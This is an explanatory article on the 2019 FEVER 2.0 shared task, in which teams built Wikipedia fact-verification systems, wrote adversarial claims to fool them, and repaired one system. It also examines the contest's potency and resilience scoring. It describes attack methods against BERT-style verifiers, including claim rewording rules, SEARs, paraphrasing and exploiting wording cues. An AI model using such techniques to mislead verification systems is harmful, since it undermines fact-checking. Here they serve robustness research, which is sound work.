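# The FEVER 2.0 shared task: building, breaking and fixing fact-verification systems

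## What did the verifiers in the contest have to do?

FEVER 2.0 was a 2019 contest for computer programs that check factual claims against Wikipedia. Some teams built the programs, others wrote claims they hoped the programs would misjudge, and one team repaired its program afterwards. FEVER stands for Fact Extraction and VERification and was originally the name of a dataset of 185,445 short claims that researchers at the University of Sheffield and Amazon released in 2018.

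A verifier is a program that receives a single-sentence claim, such as "Lily James has been on TV". It must find and return the Wikipedia sentences that support or refute the claim, and give the claim one of three labels: Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. The builders trained their verifiers on the FEVER claims, so how people had produced those claims affected what the verifiers learned.

### Writing and labelling the claims

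*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes two stages of work by a team of 50 annotators. In the first, an annotator received a random sentence from the introduction of one of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and used it to write claims, each giving one fact about the page's subject. The annotator was also shown the opening sentences of the pages linked from that sentence and could use them in the claims. For example, given a sentence about India's neighbours, an annotator could write that India borders the world's most populous country, using the population fact from the linked page on China.

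Next the annotator altered the claims. The instructions start from "Barack Obama toured the UK" and show six kinds of change:

- a rephrasing (he visited some places in the United Kingdom)
- a negation (he has never been to the UK)
- a swap for something similar (he visited France)
- a swap for something dissimilar (he attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner)
- a more specific version (he made a state visit to London)
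- a more general version (he visited a country in the EU)

In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so the researchers redesigned the interface to highlight any altered claim that contained the word.

In the second stage, annotators labelled each claim. They knew which page it came from but not which sentence. They had to decide whether the sentences they had picked out, without their own knowledge of the world, gave strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. For example, Shakira's page calls her a Colombian singer, but people can hold two citizenships, so the researchers advised labelling "Shakira is Canadian" as NotEnoughInfo unless Wikipedia had something more explicit. The researchers avoided the labels "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is only one source among many.

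The labels are fairly reliable. When the researchers checked 227 examples, they found 91.2% correct, and only four had the wrong label. The recorded evidence is less complete. Expert annotators with no time limit searched a sample of claims again, and the regular annotators had found 72.36% of the evidence that the experts found.

### Evidence sets

For every Supported or Refuted claim, the dataset lists one or more evidence sets, each a group of sentences that together settle the claim. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, illustrate this with the Lily James claim, which has two sets. One is a single sentence from her page, which states that she began her career in the British television series *Just William*. The other combines a sentence from her page that mentions her role in the period drama *Downton Abbey* with a sentence from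 the *Downton Abbey* page that identifies it as a television series. Either set is enough to settle the claim, but half of the second set is not, because the sentence about her role doesn't state that the drama was on television.

Some claims, called multi-hop claims, need evidence from more than one sentence or page. For example, to check whether the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a verifier needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank. In the original data, 16.82% of claims required multiple sentences and 12.15% required multiple pages.

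### Two ways of scoring a prediction

Label accuracy is the share of claims with the right label. The FEVER score also demands the evidence. Write *y* for the right label of a claim and *ŷ* for the verifier's label, **E** for the claim's list of evidence sets and *Ê* for the sentences that the verifier returned. Over *N* claims,

$$\text{label accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i\right]$$

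$$\text{FEVER score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i \text{ and } \left(y_i = \text{NotEnoughInfo or } E \subseteq \hat{E}_i \text{ for some } E \in \mathbf{E}_i\right)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Four invented predictions show the difference.

| Claim | Right label | Verifier's label | Evidence returned | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
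|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily James has been on TV | Supported | Supported | The *Just William* sentence | 1 | 1 |
| The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous US county | Supported | Supported | Only the sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County | 1 | 0 |
| Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni | Refuted | Supported | The right sentence, which names Peter Yates as director | 0 | 0 |
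| Shakira is Canadian | NotEnoughInfo | NotEnoughInfo | None | 1 | 1 |

The verifier labelled three claims of four correctly, for a label accuracy of 75%, but its FEVER score is 50%. Partial evidence earns nothing.

A correct NotEnoughInfo answer earns its point without any evidence, as the Shakira claim did. The official test set holds equal numbers of the three labels, so a program that answered NotEnoughInfo every time would have a label accuracy and a FEVER score of 33.33%. That is more than the 27.45% FEVER score of the organisers' baseline verifier in the first contest. When Thorne and Vlachos reworded claims with automatic rules, a verifier named Papelo answered NotEnoughInfo to most of them, and on balanced data this raised its score.

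Surplus sentences don't lower a verifier's score, whatever they contain. By default, the scoring program accepts up to five sentences per claim, and only one complete set of evidence has to be among them, so a verifier benefits from returning all five.

### From claim to label in three steps

Most later verifiers kept the three-step structure of the baseline by Thorne and colleagues. The first step, page retrieval, ranks Wikipedia pages by the words and word pairs they share with the claim, giving rare words more weight, and keeps the top five. The second, sentence selection, ranks the sentences on those pages in much the same way and again keeps five. In the last step, inference, a neural network takes the claim and the five sentences and outputs a label.

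Each step can use only what the previous step passed on, and most of the baseline's loss in accuracy came from retrieval. On the development set (claims kept out of training and used to tune systems), the five pages contained a complete evidence set for 55.30% of the claims that needed one. After sentence selection, this fell to 44.22%. Even with perfect inference, including on NotEnoughInfo claims, the baseline could then have labelled at most 62.81% of all claims correctly with proper evidence. The network labelled 80.82% of claims correctly when given the correct sentences, but the full baseline scored 31.87% on the test set when evidence counted and 50.91% when it did not.

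NotEnoughInfo claims come without evidence sentences, so the researchers had to create examples to train the inference network. They tried pairing each claim with a random Wikipedia sentence, and alternatively with a sentence from the page most similar to the claim. With random sentences, the network scored higher in isolation (88.00% against 80.82%), but the full verifier scored lower (23.53% against 32.57%). Real retrieval returns sentences that are on topic but neither support nor refute the claim, and a network whose NotEnoughInfo examples were all irrelevant sentences misclassified these as support or refutation.

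### The first contest, in 2018

Twenty-three teams entered the first FEVER contest in July 2018, and 19 of them beat the baseline. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, the official report by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, gives the best FEVER score as 64.21%. A year later, attackers targeted the four leading verifiers. In the table, evidence recall is the share of claims needing evidence for which the verifier returned a complete set. Evidence precision is the share of returned sentences that belonged to the recorded evidence.

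| Verifier | Evidence precision (%) | Evidence recall (%) | Label accuracy (%) | FEVER score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC (University of North Carolina) | 42.27 | 70.91 | 68.21 | 64.21 |
| UCLMR (University College London) | 22.16 | 82.84 | 67.62 | 62.52 |
| Athene (Technical University of Darmstadt) | 23.61 | 85.19 | 65.46 | 61.58 |
| Papelo | 92.18 | 50.02 | 61.08 | 57.36 |
| Organisers' baseline | 11.28 | 47.87 | 48.84 | 27.45 |

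Much of the gain came from finding pages by name. UCLMR looked for Wikipedia titles inside the claim, and Athene sent the claim's noun phrases to Wikipedia's search engine. UNC matched keywords against titles, then ranked the candidates by page views. Thorne and colleagues call this a clever use of a bias in the data, since the claims came from popular pages. All of these methods rely on the claim naming its subject.

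The leading systems differed in how they combined sentences at the inference step. UNC joined the sentences into one text before classifying, while UCLMR compared each sentence with the claim separately and used a small neural network to merge the results. Athene had the best evidence recall of the four but came third, so retrieval was no longer the only limit on performance.

The annotators had missed some evidence, so a verifier could lose points for selecting a valid sentence that nobody had recorded. The organisers had people check such sentences after the contest. Christos Christodoulopoulos, one of the organisers, explained in Amazon Science's *Public release of fact-checking dataset quickly begins to pay dividends* that they did not want to penalise a system "just because it's better than human". The checks came too late for the official report, so its scores are based on the original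 evidence. According to Amazon Science's *The FEVER data set*, another 39 teams submitted verifiers before the second workshop and raised the top score to 70%.

### Had the verifiers learned to check facts?

Verifiers scored highly on claims from the same source, but it was unclear how they did so. Thorne and Vlachos suspected that the annotators, writing thousands of claims, had reused a common set of constructions. They counted word pairs in the training claims and found "is a", "was born", "directed by" and "starred in" among the most frequent. A verifier could do well on such claims by learning these patterns, but might then fail when the same fact was worded differently.

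There was soon good evidence that a claim's wording also helped to predict its label. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to label FEVER claims without seeing any evidence. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label, and came within about eight points of UNC's complete verifier. The telling words were mostly negations. In the training data, 83% of the uses of "did not" and 90% of the uses of "yet to" were in Refuted claims, though only about a fifth of the training claims are Refuted. One would expect such phrases from annotators who had to make true sentences false and found it hard to do so subtly.

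The FEVER score partly protects against guessing from a claim's wording, since a program that returns no sentences gets no credit for Supported or Refuted claims. But a verifier can still retrieve the right sentences in its first two steps and then choose the label from the claim's wording, which would not be visible in the score.

To test for this, Schuster and colleagues wrote new claims and new evidence by hand. For each original pair, they wrote a second pair with the same label but a contrary fact, so that each claim was supported by one piece of evidence and refuted by the other. The wording of a claim therefore gave no clue to the label. The accuracy of UNC's inference network fell from 81.8% on ordinary Supported and Refuted claims to 58.7% on the new pairs, where random guessing gives 50%. Wording may not explain the whole drop. The invented evidence often contradicts the real world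 (in one example, Magic Johnson played only for the Giants), which could also mislead a network that relies on remembered facts. And when the researchers reweighted the training data to cancel the give-away phrases, BERT's accuracy on the new pairs rose only from 58.3% to 61.6%.

Later work confirmed the basic finding but also showed its limits. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a similar language model scored 61.50% from FEVER claims alone and 88.93% with evidence, so the evidence certainly helped. The problem was also avoidable. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor dataset that adds tables to the evidence, a model given only the claim reached 58% accuracy, against 56% for always choosing the most common label.

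### Where the build-break-fix format came from

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) gives this worry about cues in the training data as a reason to test verifiers against hostile claims. The contest's format came from computer security. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes contests from 2015 with 116 teams. Builders had about two weeks to write a program to a given specification, such as a tamper-proof log for an art gallery's alarm system or the software that connects a cash machine to its bank.

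Breakers could then download the programs and read their source code. To claim a defect, they had to submit a test case that exposed it. For ordinary bugs, the organisers' infrastructure ran each test on a correct reference program, the oracle, and accepted it only if the oracle passed and the target failed. A security hole earned four times as many points as an ordinary bug. Breakers could submit only a limited number of tests against each program, and teams that found the same defect split the points, which encouraged them to look for bugs that others would miss. In the last phase builders repaired their programs, and if one repair fixed several failing tests, those tests counted as a single defect. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019), a longer account that covers 156 teams, reports that breakers who had also built a qualifying program found more security bugs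 than those who had not.

Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, applied the idea to language, but without a fixing phase. In the main task, systems had to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Breakers made pairs by slightly changing sentences from a given collection. "I love this movie!" might become "I'm mad for this movie!", which is just as positive but contains "mad", a word that a crude system would take as negative. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong, because only then could one trace the failure to the change. The organisers encouraged breakers to explain each change. Between 24% and 29% of the pairs broke any given system.

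When the contest format moved to language, it lost its oracle, because no reference program can decide whether a film review is positive. The breakers therefore supplied the answers themselves. Ettinger and colleagues found some of these answers questionable and recommended that outsiders check them in future contests. FEVER 2.0 restored the fixing phase, let breakers write entirely new claims, and had its organisers check the submissions by hand.

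## How did the building, breaking and fixing phases run?

FEVER 2.0 ran during 2019. In March, Thorne and Vlachos published the rules for breakers, with a sample attack. On 10 May, the organisers invited papers for a workshop where the teams would present their work. The call for papers, FEVER's *The Second Workshop on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2019), set deadlines of 19 August for submissions and 30 September for final versions. The workshop took place in Hong Kong on 3 November.

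Neither the call nor the organisers' report on the contest dates the three phases. All three had probably ended by late September, because a paper by one breaking team, Kim and Allan's *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, already gives a score for the only repaired verifier. The paper also shows how a breaker used the organisers' test server.

### Building: verifiers that others could run

In the first contest, teams uploaded their verifiers' answers to a fixed set of claims. This time the breakers had not yet written the claims, so the organisers needed the verifiers themselves. Each builder submitted a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run on another computer.

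The organisers also supplied a common interface, the *FEVER2.0 builder API* by j6mes. Every verifier had to accept a list of claims and return a label for each, with a list of evidence sentences identified by Wikipedia page and line number. This let the organisers send any new claim to all the verifiers at once. The format had no field for a verifier's confidence or for candidate pages it had discarded.

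Eight verifiers took part: the organisers' baseline, the four best from 2018 and three new ones. The workshop's proceedings, *Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019), report a further 59 teams in the ongoing FEVER task, which involved no attacks.

| Verifier | Finding pages and sentences | Choosing the label |
|---|---|---|
| DOMLIN (new) | Athene's page retrieval, then two rounds of sentence selection with BERT | BERT |
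| CUNLP (new) | Google search and rare-word matching, then a network that picks sentences one by one | BERT |
| GPLSI (new) | Athene's page retrieval, then a comparison of who did what to whom | Athene's network |
| UNC | Keyword matches with page titles, page views and a neural matching network | A network of the same type, reading all the sentences as one text |
| UCLMR | Wikipedia titles that appear in the claim | A network that judges each sentence separately, then another that merges the results |
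| Athene | Wikipedia searches for the claim's noun phrases | Enhanced ESIM, a network that compares two texts |
| Papelo | Rare-word matching for pages, then an inference network to select sentences | A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models |
| Baseline | Rare-word matching for both pages and sentences | Decomposable attention, a network that matches words in the claim to words in the evidence |

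DOMLIN came from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Stammbach and Neumann (2019, *Team DOMLIN*) designed its two rounds of sentence selection for multi-hop claims, where a reader needs one piece of evidence to know what to look for next. For the claim about the Rodney King riots, once the first round finds the sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County, the second can use both that sentence and the claim to search for the county's population rank.

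CUNLP, the team from Columbia University and partners, chose among candidate sentences with a pointer network, a neural network that selects from the items it receives. Each choice depended on the earlier ones. The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, using the contest's own measure, the FEVER score, as the reward (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020, *DeSePtion*).

GPLSI changed only the middle step of Athene's verifier. It broke the claim and each candidate sentence into triples of subject, action and object, then compared their meanings. For the claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed *Bullitt*, this should favour a sentence about somebody directing the film over one that only mentions it.

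### How independent were the eight verifiers?

Athene, DOMLIN and GPLSI all used the same module to find pages. If it missed a page that a claim needed, all three verifiers failed on that claim. Breakers earned points according to the average failure across all eight verifiers, so a claim that exposed a gap in Athene's module earned at least three-eighths of the maximum. The module searches for the claim's noun phrases, so an obvious way to attack it is to write claims that don't name their subject.

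The systems overlapped in other ways too. The baseline, Papelo and CUNLP all searched for pages by rare words, although CUNLP added Google's results. DOMLIN's two-round selection built on UNC's work, and both DOMLIN and CUNLP used BERT, which appeared only after the first contest. Because the eight verifiers were not independent designs, their failures on the same claim were not independent either.

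Systems that shared components could still give different answers. GPLSI and Athene used the same page retrieval and the same inference network, but when Kim and Allan tried five claims on both, one system was right and the other wrong on four of them. Sentence selection, the step between retrieval and inference, evidently mattered a great deal, though five claims are a small sample.

The verifiers also differed in their training data. Thorne and Vlachos found that UCLMR's released model, unlike the others they tested, was trained on the development set as well as the training set, and they suspected that this helped it against their own attack. CUNLP later made most of its attacks by altering development-set claims, so if the contest used the same UCLMR model, that model had already been trained on the originals of many of the claims it faced.

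### Breaking: 50 claims at a time

The organisers gave the breakers a test server, called the sandbox, that hosted the verifiers. According to Thorne and colleagues, a team could submit 50 claims twice a day and receive the FEVER score of every hosted verifier. At that rate, testing a full submission of 1,000 claims would take ten days.

Breakers in the earlier security contests could read their targets' source code, but the FEVER 2.0 sandbox did not show how a verifier reached its answer. A breaker had to guess at a weakness, write some claims and see whether the scores fell. Breakers could then compare types of claim and drop those that most verifiers handled well. Because the scores covered all the verifiers, breakers could also look for shared weaknesses.

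The sandbox's limit on queries ruled out automated attacks that need many of them. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues tried one such attack in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*. It searches for rewording rules that change a verifier's label but not the claim's meaning. The number of queries it needs grows with the square of the number of claims, so a sample of 1,000 claims would need on the order of a million queries, which would take about 27 years in the sandbox.

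Breakers had more access to the 2018 verifiers than to the new ones, because the 2018 builders had released their trained models and Thorne and Vlachos packaged them as Docker images for participants. A breaker with a suitable computer could run them without a daily limit or look inside them. Teams could also test attacks on a model they had trained themselves, as CUNLP did to choose some of its word replacements.

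### What one team learned from the sandbox

Kim and Allan, who competed as NbAuzDrLqg, published results for five claims that they tried while developing their attacks. The counts below tally their results for seven verifiers.

| Claim | Right label | Verifiers with the right label | Right label and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama is the first US president to be born in America | Refuted | 3 of 7 | 0 |
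| Indonesia has a larger population than the town of Abu Al-Khaseeb | Supported | 3 of 7 | 0 |
| More than 10 people have walked on the moon | Supported | 3 of 7 | 0 |
| Borneo is larger than Crete | Supported | 2 of 7 | 1 (UNC) |
| Apollo astronauts did not actually walk on the Moon | Refuted | 3 of 7 | 0 |

Most of these claims are easy for a person to check, but each poses a particular difficulty for a verifier. To refute the Obama claim, a verifier must find an earlier president who was born in America. The claim about walking on the moon names nobody, and its evidence gives a different number (twelve). Wikipedia's article on moon-landing conspiracy theories contains a sentence almost identical to the Apollo claim, and a verifier could mistake that sentence for support.

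The verifiers gave the right label in 14 of 35 cases, but only one of those also had the right evidence. Labels alone were a poor guide to quality here, since even the weak baseline labelled four of the five claims correctly, while Papelo and CUNLP labelled none correctly. The evidence results may be too harsh. Kim and Allan note that four of the claims could have many valid pieces of evidence, and the scoring could credit only the sentences they had listed.

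Kim and Allan's account doesn't quite match the organisers'. They list seven verifiers in the sandbox, while Thorne and colleagues list eight. The missing one is DOMLIN, which may have arrived late. Kim and Allan also knew which verifiers had labelled each claim correctly, including new verifiers that nobody had released separately. They could not have learned this from FEVER scores alone, which don't distinguish a wrong label from missing evidence. The sandbox therefore seems to have returned more than the overall scores that the organisers describe.

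### Rules for the final submission

Each breaking team could submit up to 1,000 claims, none of them from the original FEVER data. A third had to be Supported, a third Refuted and a third NotEnoughInfo. Supported and Refuted claims needed evidence sentences from Wikipedia, as in the original dataset. The organisers also asked teams to note how they had produced each claim, and later used these notes to compare types of attack.

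The organisers then annotated the submissions by hand, checking that each claim was grammatical, had the right label and followed the guidelines for the original data. The cap of 1,000 claims made this manageable. Without these checks, a breaker could have appeared to fool every verifier with a mislabelled claim. However, the organisers had also entered their own attacks, so they were judging some of their own claims.

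Teams wrote some claims to meet the requirement for balance. Most of Kim and Allan's attacks produced Supported or Refuted claims, so they added 30 NotEnoughInfo claims that they did not consider particularly adversarial, about 15% of their submission. The text generator used by TMLab, the Samsung team, produced very few Supported claims, so the team wrote some by hand (Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka, 2019, *TMLab*).

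### Who attacked, and with how many claims

The organisers gave the fixers half of the claims and kept the other half as a hidden test set. The submissions differed greatly in size.

| Source of the claims | Claims submitted | Claims in the hidden set | Share of the hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab (Samsung R&D Institute Poland) | 155 | 79 | 7% |
| NbAuzDrLqg (University of Massachusetts Amherst) | 203 | 102 | 9% |
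| CUNLP (Columbia University and partners) | 1,000 | 501 | 42% |
| Organisers' rules | 1,000 | 498 | 42% |
| Total | 2,358 | 1,180 | 100% |

These numbers include claims that the annotators judged incorrect. The hidden set sizes come from Hidey and colleagues, whose table lists 501 hidden claims for their own team, CUNLP, while their text gives 499. The table must be right, because only 501 brings the total to the 1,180 they report, and CUNLP's official correctness rate of 81.44% matches 408 claims out of 501 but no whole number out of 499. Hidey and colleagues also count 1,174 released claims, so the released and hidden sets together are four claims short of the submitted total.

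CUNLP and the organisers together wrote 85% of the hidden claims, so any figure that pools all the claims mostly reflects those two sets. TMLab won the breaking phase with a set of 79 claims, so a few unusually hard or easy ones could change its score much more than CUNLP's.

Thorne and colleagues count five adversaries in their summary and three qualifying breaking teams in their conclusion. The three teams were TMLab, CUNLP and NbAuzDrLqg. The other two adversaries were the organisers, whose rule-based attack served as a baseline, and Papelo, the team behind one of the 2018 verifiers.

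Papelo's set contained only NotEnoughInfo claims, which broke the rule that labels be balanced. The organisers published its score but excluded the set from the ranking and from the test of the verifiers. The rule matters because a program that always answered NotEnoughInfo would score 100% on such a set if the labels were correct.

### Fixing: one team, familiar attacks

In the last phase, fixers received the released half of the claims and could use it to retrain or redesign a verifier. Both the original builders and newcomers could enter, but only CUNLP submitted a repaired verifier. CUNLP was also the only team to take part in all three phases.

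The same breakers produced the released and hidden claims, using the same methods for both. The fixing phase could therefore show whether a team could repair weaknesses it knew about, but not whether the repaired verifier would withstand a new kind of attack.

CUNLP had another advantage because it had written 501 of the 1,180 hidden claims. Hidey and colleagues report training their verifier on the original FEVER claims, so it did not simply memorise the answers to the attacks. But they designed its new parts to handle multi-hop claims and dates, two of the main targets of their own attacks.

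## How were attacks and verifiers scored?

The contest ranked breakers by potency and verifiers by resilience. Both measures use the FEVER score, which requires the right evidence as well as the right label. A breaker's potency is higher when verifiers get low FEVER scores on its attacks, and a verifier's resilience is higher when it gets high FEVER scores on the attacks. Both measures also depend on how many of a breaker's claims were sound, because a faulty claim can lower a verifier's score without exposing a weakness.

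Suppose a breaker submits "Bullitt is a movie directed by Peter Yates" and labels it Refuted by mistake. A good verifier finds the sentence that names Yates as the director and answers Supported. The scoring program marks this answer wrong because it differs from the breaker's label. If all eight verifiers get the claim right, the claim looks like a perfect attack.

Garbled claims cause a similar problem. If a breaker's software replaces a person's name with "he", neither a verifier nor a human reader can find the right page.

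### Potency

The correctness rate is the share of a breaker's claims that the annotators accepted as grammatical, correctly labelled and within the guidelines for the original data. Write $c_a$ for the correctness rate of breaker $a$, $S$ for the set of verifiers and $f_{s,a}$ for the FEVER score of verifier $s$ on that breaker's claims, as a fraction between 0 and 1. Then

$$\text{raw potency}(a) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left(1 - f_{s,a}\right)$$

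$$\text{potency}(a) = c_a \times \text{raw potency}(a)$$

If every verifier fails on every claim in a set, the set's raw potency is 100%, but its potency is 75% if the annotators reject a quarter of those claims.

Kim and Allan call the final score "adjusted potency", as do Hidey and colleagues, but Thorne and colleagues call it "potency" in the official report. That report doesn't include the raw figures, which come from the breaking teams' own papers.

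| Source of the claims | Raw potency (%) | Correctness rate (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 78.80 | 84.81 | 66.83 |
| CUNLP | 68.51 | 81.44 | 55.79 |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 79.66 | 64.71 | 51.54 |
| Organisers' rules | 60.34 | 82.33 | 49.68 |

NbAuzDrLqg had the highest raw potency but came third because the annotators rejected more than a third of its claims. With TMLab's correctness rate and the same raw potency, it would have scored 67.56% and won. TMLab had about 15% of its claims rejected, which Niewiński and colleagues attribute mostly to grammatical errors such as repeated words and wrong verb forms. Hidey and colleagues report a raw potency of 79.97% for TMLab, but multiplying that by the correctness rate gives 67.82%, which doesn't match the official score, so TMLab's own figure of 78.80% must be correct.

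Many of NbAuzDrLqg's rejected claims came from an attack the team called NotClear. Kim and Allan looked for Wikipedia sentences containing phrases such as "it is not clear", turned the doubtful statement into a claim and labelled it NotEnoughInfo. In their published results, annotators rejected 17 of 20 such claims. One of the team's examples is the claim that Arnold Droz-Farny proved the Droz-Farny line theorem in 1899. According to Wikipedia, he stated the theorem that year, but it is not clear whether he had a proof.

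The annotators rejected NotEnoughInfo as the label for this claim. Kim and Allan could not tell whether the annotators had treated the "not clear" sentence as evidence or had found something on another page. Either way, a verifier that agreed with the annotators lost the point. The team's label looks defensible, so the correctness rate partly reflects how the annotators read the guidelines, not only how careful the breakers were.

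### The organisers' trial of the metric

The organisers tested potency on automatic attacks in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*. Thorne and colleagues used three methods of rewriting FEVER claims to attack six verifiers (the four best from 2018 and two baselines). For each attack, they scored a balanced sample of 1,000 claims and had annotators who didn't know which attack had produced each claim check about 100 of them.

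One attack used the organisers' hand-written rules, which reword or negate common types of claim. Another used SEARs (Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules), which searches automatically for rewording rules but needed too many queries to run in the contest's sandbox. The researchers derived three sets of these rules, two from UNC's answers to FEVER claims and one from a program that classifies film reviews.

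The paraphrasing attack replaced nouns and adjectives with related words from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, then translated the result into another language and back. A translation model scored how probable each paraphrase was. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter, which tended to stray from the original meaning, and the highest-scoring quarter, because some nonsense with many repeated words scored extremely high.

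| Attack | Raw potency (%) | Correctness rate (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' rules | 63.16 | 89.5 | 56.53 |
| No attack (unmodified claims) | 44.79 | 97.0 | 43.46 |
| SEARs, from UNC's answers to 9,999 claims | 57.84 | 62.5 | 36.15 |
| SEARs, from UNC's answers to 1,000 claims | 53.90 | 55.0 | 29.65 |
| SEARs, from a film-review classifier | 47.36 | 50.0 | 23.68 |
| Paraphrasing | 65.64 | 34.0 | 22.32 |

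The paraphrasing attack appeared to do the most damage but came last, because only about a third of its claims were correct. It chose synonyms for the wrong sense of a word and replaced names with pronouns. With about 100 annotated claims, the 34% correctness rate has a margin of error of roughly nine points, but even at 43% the attack's potency would have been only about 28%.

SEARs often replaced "a" with "the" or deleted words such as "only", which can change whether a claim is true. Even the hand-written rules sometimes produced faulty claims. A rule that turns "X is a Y" into "There is a Y called X" changed "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

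The correctness rate for the organisers' rules was about 90% in this trial and 82.33% in the contest. The organisers used versions of the same attack both times, so either the claims they sampled or the annotators' standards must have differed.

### Errors that no attack caused

Unmodified FEVER claims came second in the trial. They scored 43.46% because the verifiers already failed on many of them. Potency therefore measures how often verifiers fail on a set of claims, not how many of those failures the attack caused.

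In the contest's published scores, the eight verifiers had an average FEVER score of 58.34% on the ordinary test claims, equivalent to a raw potency of 41.66%. TMLab's raw potency was about 37 points higher than this, and that of the organisers' rules was about 19 points higher. The deliberately simple baseline verifier, which failed on 72.55% of ordinary claims, accounts for part of the 41.66%.

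Ettinger and colleagues had avoided this problem in their film-review contest by scoring each altered sentence together with its original. FEVER 2.0 could have done the same for claims that breakers made by altering existing ones, as CUNLP often did. This would not have worked for TMLab's generated claims, which had no originals.

Subtracting the background error rate would not have changed the order of the raw scores, since all breakers faced the same verifiers. But TMLab's potency of 66.83% doesn't mean that its methods caused two-thirds of the verifiers' answers to be wrong.

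### Resilience

A verifier's resilience is its average FEVER score over the breakers' sets, with each set weighted by its correctness rate. If $A$ is the set of breakers,

$$\text{resilience}(s) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} c_a \, f_{s,a}}{\sum_{a \in A} c_a}$$

The weights make a verifier's failures count for less when the claims come from a breaker with a lower correctness rate. They made little difference because the four rates were all between 65% and 85%. The eight verifiers had an average resilience of 28.55%, which would have been 28.17% with equal weights for the four sets.

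The rules that Thorne and Vlachos published in March 2019 defined resilience differently, as a verifier's FEVER score on the pooled accepted claims of all breakers. Every accepted claim therefore counted equally. The final formula instead gave each breaker's set a similar weight, whatever its size. The numbers of accepted claims below are calculated from the correctness rates and the sizes of the hidden sets.

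| Source of the claims | Accepted claims in the hidden set | Share of a pooled score | Share of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 67 | 7% | 27% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 66 | 7% | 21% |
| CUNLP | 408 | 43% | 26% |
| Organisers' rules | 410 | 43% | 26% |

With pooling, a verifier could have scored well by handling only the attacks by CUNLP and the organisers. The final formula rewards a verifier for handling different kinds of attack, but it makes the result depend heavily on a few claims. Each TMLab claim counted about six and a half times as much as each CUNLP claim. A verifier that got one more TMLab claim right gained about 0.34 points of resilience, and the verifiers in second and third place were only 0.01 points apart.

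The choice also made the verifiers look worse, because the final formula gave almost half the weight to the two small sets, which were the hardest. If all 1,180 hidden claims are counted equally, the verifiers' average FEVER score works out at 33.3%, nearly five points above their average resilience. Hidey and colleagues list the resilience figures as FEVER scores on the contest's test set, so readers could mistake them for the share of claims each verifier got right.

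The published scores do at least agree with each other. Averaging the resilience formula over all the verifiers gives

$$\text{average resilience} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a \in A} c_a \times \text{raw potency}(a)}{\sum_{a \in A} c_a}$$

The weighted average on the right, over the four sets, is 71.45%. Subtracting it from 100% gives 28.55%, the same as the average of the eight published resilience scores. Including Papelo's disqualified set would give 28.61%.

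### Did rejected claims count towards potency?

Under the March rules, only accepted claims would enter the scores. The organisers would calculate the verifiers' average failure rate on those claims, then multiply it by the breaker's acceptance rate. The final report gives nearly the same formula but doesn't mention removing rejected claims first. The published figures suggest that the organisers kept them in, although no account of the contest states this explicitly.

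Raw potency appears to have been calculated over all claims, not only the accepted ones, in the two smaller sets. Eight verifiers each judged TMLab's 79 hidden claims, making 632 predictions, and its raw potency of 78.80% corresponds to 498 failures. The 67 accepted claims alone would give 536 predictions, and no whole number of failures out of 536 gives 78.80%, since 422 failures give 78.73% and 423 give 78.92%. NbAuzDrLqg's 79.66% fits 650 failures in 816 predictions on all 102 of its claims, but no whole number of failures on its 66 accepted claims. In the two large sets, one prediction changes the percentage too little for this check to show which claims were counted.

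The official report also breaks down only the accepted claims by type of attack. It lists 44 accepted claims from TMLab's text generator with an average FEVER score of 38.07%, which is exactly 134 successes. If TMLab's raw potency had covered only accepted claims, the whole set could have had no more than 114 successes.

Hidey and colleagues describe adjusted potency as the potency of the correct examples, which suggests a plain failure rate on accepted claims. That description doesn't fit these numbers, because it would give TMLab 75.0% rather than the official 66.83%.

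Including rejected claims in raw potency can distort the final score because the formula multiplies two averages without accounting for which claims were faulty. Suppose two breakers each submit 100 claims, and the annotators accept 50 from each. The verifiers get all of the first breaker's accepted claims right and all of the rejected ones wrong. For the second breaker, the results are reversed. Both breakers have a raw potency of 50% and a correctness rate of 50%, which gives each a potency of 25%. Under the March rules, the first would have scored 0% and the second 50%.

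The final method, which scales the whole score, makes sense when annotators check only a sample. In the organisers' trial, annotators checked about 100 of each attack's 1,000 claims, so nobody knew which of the other 900 to remove, and scaling was the best available correction. But in the contest, annotators checked the submissions in full, so the organisers could have scored each accepted claim individually.

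For TMLab, the difference was about three points. Under the March rules, its score would have been 63.6%. All 134 successes came from accepted claims, so either every verifier failed on all 12 rejected claims or the scoring program counted those claims as failures.

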